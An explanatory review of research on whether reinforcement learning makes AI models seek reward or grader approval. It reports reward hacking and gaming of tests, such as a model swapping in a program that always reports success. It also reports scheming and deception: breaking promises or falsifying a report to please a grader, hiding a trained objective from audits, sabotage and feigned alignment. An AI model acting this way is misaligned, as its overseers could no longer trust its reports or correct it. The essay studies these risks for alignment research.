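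The argument also doesn't cover every algorithm. The writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute. TAMER is a clear example of an agent designed to aim at approval.

By 2025, Turner had withdrawn one of his supporting arguments, which assumed that a learner would form other goals before it learned about reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, graders and AI training before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have a computation such as "what will the grader want?" that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the start. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

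### Learning to play for approval

Ajeya Cotra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model called Alex on many kinds of task, using human feedback and automatic rewards. Alex understands that it is a model in training and knows a lot about the people who grade it. Those people make mistakes, and sometimes reward a misleading answer more than an honest one. Alex can therefore get more reward by working out what will score best, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", than by always being honest.

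Suppose graders prefer the honest answer in 95 cases out of 100 and a pleasing falsehood in the other five. A model that is always honest gets their approval 95% of the time. A model that instead gives whichever answer it predicts they will prefer does better if its predictions are right 99% of the time, but worse if they are right only 90% of the time. The argument therefore applies to capable models, and becomes stronger as they get better at predicting what graders prefer.

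Cold Takes' *Appendices* to Cotra's essay argue that the obvious remedies would change how Alex earns reward but not its motive for seeking it. Magma could let people who believe the Earth is flat question Alex, and have better-informed people grade its honesty. Alex would then learn to give the answers that the best-informed graders Magma could employ would reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with the best scholars of the age as judges, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward. More varied graders would make Alex less certain whom it had to please, but it could look for clues. Magma could also set traps, such as an apparent chance for Alex to edit its own scores, and punish Alex for taking them. This would probably make Alex more careful, because it could not always tell a trap from a real opportunity.

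This is an argument from incentives, and a training run may never find the policy that earns the most reward. Cotra responds that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know how training will fall short. She would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly predict such shortfalls. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Turner's example of evolution is a shortfall of this kind, but nobody predicted it.

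### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

The researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect the third robot, the one that wants to be seen tidying. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Button presses, ratings and a reward model's scores for a chatbot's answers are all behaviorist rewards. With such a reward, punishing a learner for lying works exactly like punishing it for getting caught lying.

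Suppose a lie earns 1 if it succeeds and −5 if the grader catches it, while honesty earns 0. A clumsy lie that the grader catches 90% of the time earns −4.4 on average. A subtle lie that the grader catches 5% of the time earns +0.7. Training therefore discourages clumsy lies and encourages subtle ones, although the trainer intended to punish both.

Byrnes considers setting traps as a possible remedy, but compares it to repeatedly catching and punishing a prisoner who tries to escape. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, and would still leave if a riot opened the gates. Byrnes also considers the objection that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He answers that game-playing programs easily learn such exceptions, for example that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

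The most obvious objection is that today's chatbots have had a lot of approval training and don't seem to be plotting anything. Byrnes replies that they get most of their abilities from predicting text, and that RLHF changes them only slightly. He expects the problem to grow as more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning. This makes his argument hard to test on models trained with ordinary RLHF, but it could be tested on models that have had much more reinforcement learning.

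### Why people behave well when nobody is looking

People also grow up with approval and disapproval, yet most are honest even when no one is watching. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, attributes this to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls *Approval Reward*. It responds most strongly when another person is paying attention to us and seems pleased or displeased, but it also responds when we only imagine what that person would think. Someone who is saving for a car may feel proud each time they put money aside, months before they can buy it and even if nobody knows.

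On this account, the reward depends on thoughts as well as behaviour, so a person can't escape it by hiding. Planning to deceive a friend already feels bad, because the person imagines the friend disapproving. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose trainer secretly presses a reward button when it follows the rules. He argues that the robot would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

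The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is a hypothesis. A rival explanation is that imagined praise is pleasant only through conditioning, because real praise has so often led to good things. A conditioned reinforcer loses its power when nothing follows it, so if this explanation is right, pride should fade in someone whom nobody has praised for years, whereas it should last if the brain rewards imagined approval directly. Either way, the comparison with people gives little reassurance about software, because Byrnes knows of no way to write such a reward into a program. Language models may have picked up similar behaviour by imitating human writing, but he takes no position on whether it will survive further training.

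### Agents that ask what an overseer would say

In the 2010s, Christiano proposed agents that would use a person's judgment in a different way. An *approval-directed* agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate most highly on reflection. An ordinary approval-seeking agent tries to bring about a high rating:

$$a_{\text{seeking}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\text{rating the overseer gives after } a]$$

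$$a_{\text{directed}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\text{rating the overseer would now give to } a \text{ on reflection}]$$

Suppose the robot can put the rubbish in the bin, which takes a while, or push it under the rug at once. Afterwards, the owner would give the slow tidying 8 out of 10 and the fast tidying 9, so the approval-seeking robot uses the rug. The approval-directed robot uses the bin, because she would give the rug 1 if she thought about the plan itself. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out in 2018 that the approval-directed approach also removes the incentive to manipulate the overseer. She would reject a plan to brainwash her if she considered it now, even if it might earn a perfect rating afterwards.

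A person can't inspect every plan that an AI considers, though. Byrnes notes that people consider several plans per second, which adds up to millions a year. So the agent would need a learned substitute for its overseer, and a search through many plans would tend to find the ones that the substitute overrates. The overseer also can't usefully rate plans in a branch of science that they don't understand.

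Christiano's answer to both problems was to make the overseer stronger along with the agent. A person works with the help of several copies of the current AI, a new AI learns to imitate the team, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes doubts that this can produce very powerful systems. He wants to keep the original idea, though he has no plan for building an agent that works that way. He sees human pride as an example of the idea. Someone who is proud of their honesty would not trick a person they admire into thinking them honest, because they imagine that person would condemn the trick.

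Christiano's proposal describes how an agent should choose its actions but not how to train one. If developers reward a model for highly rated actions, they could get any of the four results in the robot example. MONA limits what a learner can gain from the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't determine what the learner comes to want either.

### Three tests that separate the motives

The four robots behave differently when the owner leaves, when deceit is easier than honest work, and when approval stops. The table covers the case where each robot knows its situation and has finished training.

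| What the robot learned | The owner leaves for good | The rug would fool her | The button breaks while she watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of using the bin | Carries on, but fails if the bin has moved | Uses the bin | Carries on |
| Wish for the rubbish to be gone | Carries on, and looks for the bin | Uses the bin | Carries on |
| Wish to be seen tidying | Stops | Uses the rug | Carries on |
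| Wish for button presses | Stops, or presses the button itself | Uses the rug | Stops |

Turner's argument suggests that the first two rows are likely, at least when the trainer rewards the task accurately. Cotra's suggests that the last two are likely in a capable model whose trainers sometimes misjudge it. She also considers models that seek reward only as a means to another goal, which might do almost anything once the owner has gone. Byrnes expects a behaviorist reward to produce the third row. An approval-directed robot would use the bin in all three tests, because the owner would say the same on reflection even if she were absent or the button were broken.

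If training continues after approval stops, the results depend on the algorithm as well. A learner that treats silence as a reward of 0 will slowly lose even a harmless habit, while COACH will keep it. So a fading habit doesn't prove that the learner wanted approval.

The tests are easy to run on a robot that knows nothing about tests, but a language model may suspect that it is secretly being watched and behave well for that reason. Researchers have therefore tried changing what a model believes about its graders.

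### Models that learn what graders like

In 2025, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to please reward models. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models' judgments, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. After training, the model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors it learned about only during testing. Separate habits for each of the 47 errors could not have produced this, so the model had learned to find out what its grader favoured and supply it. Anthropic later replicated the experiment on a Llama model and found that it also hid this objective from automated tests designed to expose it.

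These experiments show that a language model can acquire such an objective when researchers set out to create it, but not whether the objective also arises by accident. Turner cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. More recently, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) placed models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one that allowed tampering with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

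In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency at four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To change those beliefs, they trained copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy got the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

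$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{leadership prefers not-}f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{leadership prefers } f)$$

Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, and the rate is how often the model's code has it. The gap is 0 if the model uses the feature purely out of habit, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows the leadership. Naming only the grader's preference would not work, because a helpful model might assume that users want the same thing.

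Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The models had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

The most striking results concern honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

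| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty but the leadership wanted the task done. It usually lied when those beliefs were reversed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. An ordinary honesty test would have missed this, because a model that expects the grader to reward honesty will pass.

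To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in all three on short Python tasks. But on the other three tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also favours their method. The main result also comes from a single run, and training on invented documents may have altered the models in other ways. The rise between early and late training is more convincing than any single gap, because the models at both stages were trained on the same documents.

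Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a system from standard training chose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results fall short of this. The late model followed what it took to be the grader's preferences, but in the promise test that meant finishing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, includes a transcript that comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose that transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

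### Does learned cheating spread?

If a model learns to pursue reward, training it to cheat on one kind of task should make it cheat on others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that such training can also cause worse behaviour than cheating. They gave a model documents about reward hacks, then trained it in real coding environments where those hacks worked. The model cheated at coding, but it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

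The three measures that reduced it were preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is the most informative here because the model still earns reward for cheating but no longer learns to cheat against its developers' wishes. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on the computation it strengthens, not only on the action.

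Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, only partly reproduced the result with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour varied between models and runs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found essentially no misbehaviour beyond cheating. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests, and gave them no documents about hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one environment it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game, but scored close to zero on the six tests of misbehaviour from Anthropic's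 study. Telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was completely unacceptable, the opposite of inoculation, did not make it misbehave more widely either.

The models also didn't pursue reward wherever they could. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated the reward, but they often didn't look. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, which was closer to a habit than to a general wish for reward. They add that longer or more varied training might have given a different result.

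Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of the same two open models to cheat, and Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these. For one feature of Python style, training to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy graders. The two conclusions are compatible if this tendency is broad within coding but weak outside it. Short Python tasks resemble the training, while searching a maze's files requires the model to look for a grader nobody has pointed out.

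### Motives that the experiments cannot separate

A model might please its grader as an end in itself, or to keep its goals from being changed so that it can act on them later. Either kind of model would follow the grader in every test described above, but only the first would still have a reason to please a grader that had lost its power. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), members of the same team guess that current models mostly seek approval for its own sake. They propose a test in which researchers change a model's beliefs about the grader's power over its future, instead of its beliefs about what the grader likes.

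The experiments also can't distinguish wanting the grader's good opinion from wanting the reward itself. Separating the two would require a test such as convincing a model that the grader still reads its work but nobody records the scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes other motives that would look much the same in training, such as aiming to be the version that developers choose to deploy, and argues that these motives carry different risks.

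Asking the model is little help. A model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" might loosely mean "to do well", might be repeating a phrase from stories about AI, or might be pursuing reward, either as a step towards another goal or for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any question touching on reward with long speculation about what the questioner wants to hear. According to that post, the correct interpretation of the model's motive is "we can't tell what it is".

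Evidence from a model's internals does not depend on what the model reports about itself. As Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model that wants to please the grader could use this representation, and so could one that treats the grader's likely verdict as a guide to what its developers want.

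Further training on approval may not remove a model's wish for approval, because a developer can't reward a model for not trying to earn reward. If graders penalise obvious attempts to please them, a model that wants their approval has a reason to hide those attempts.
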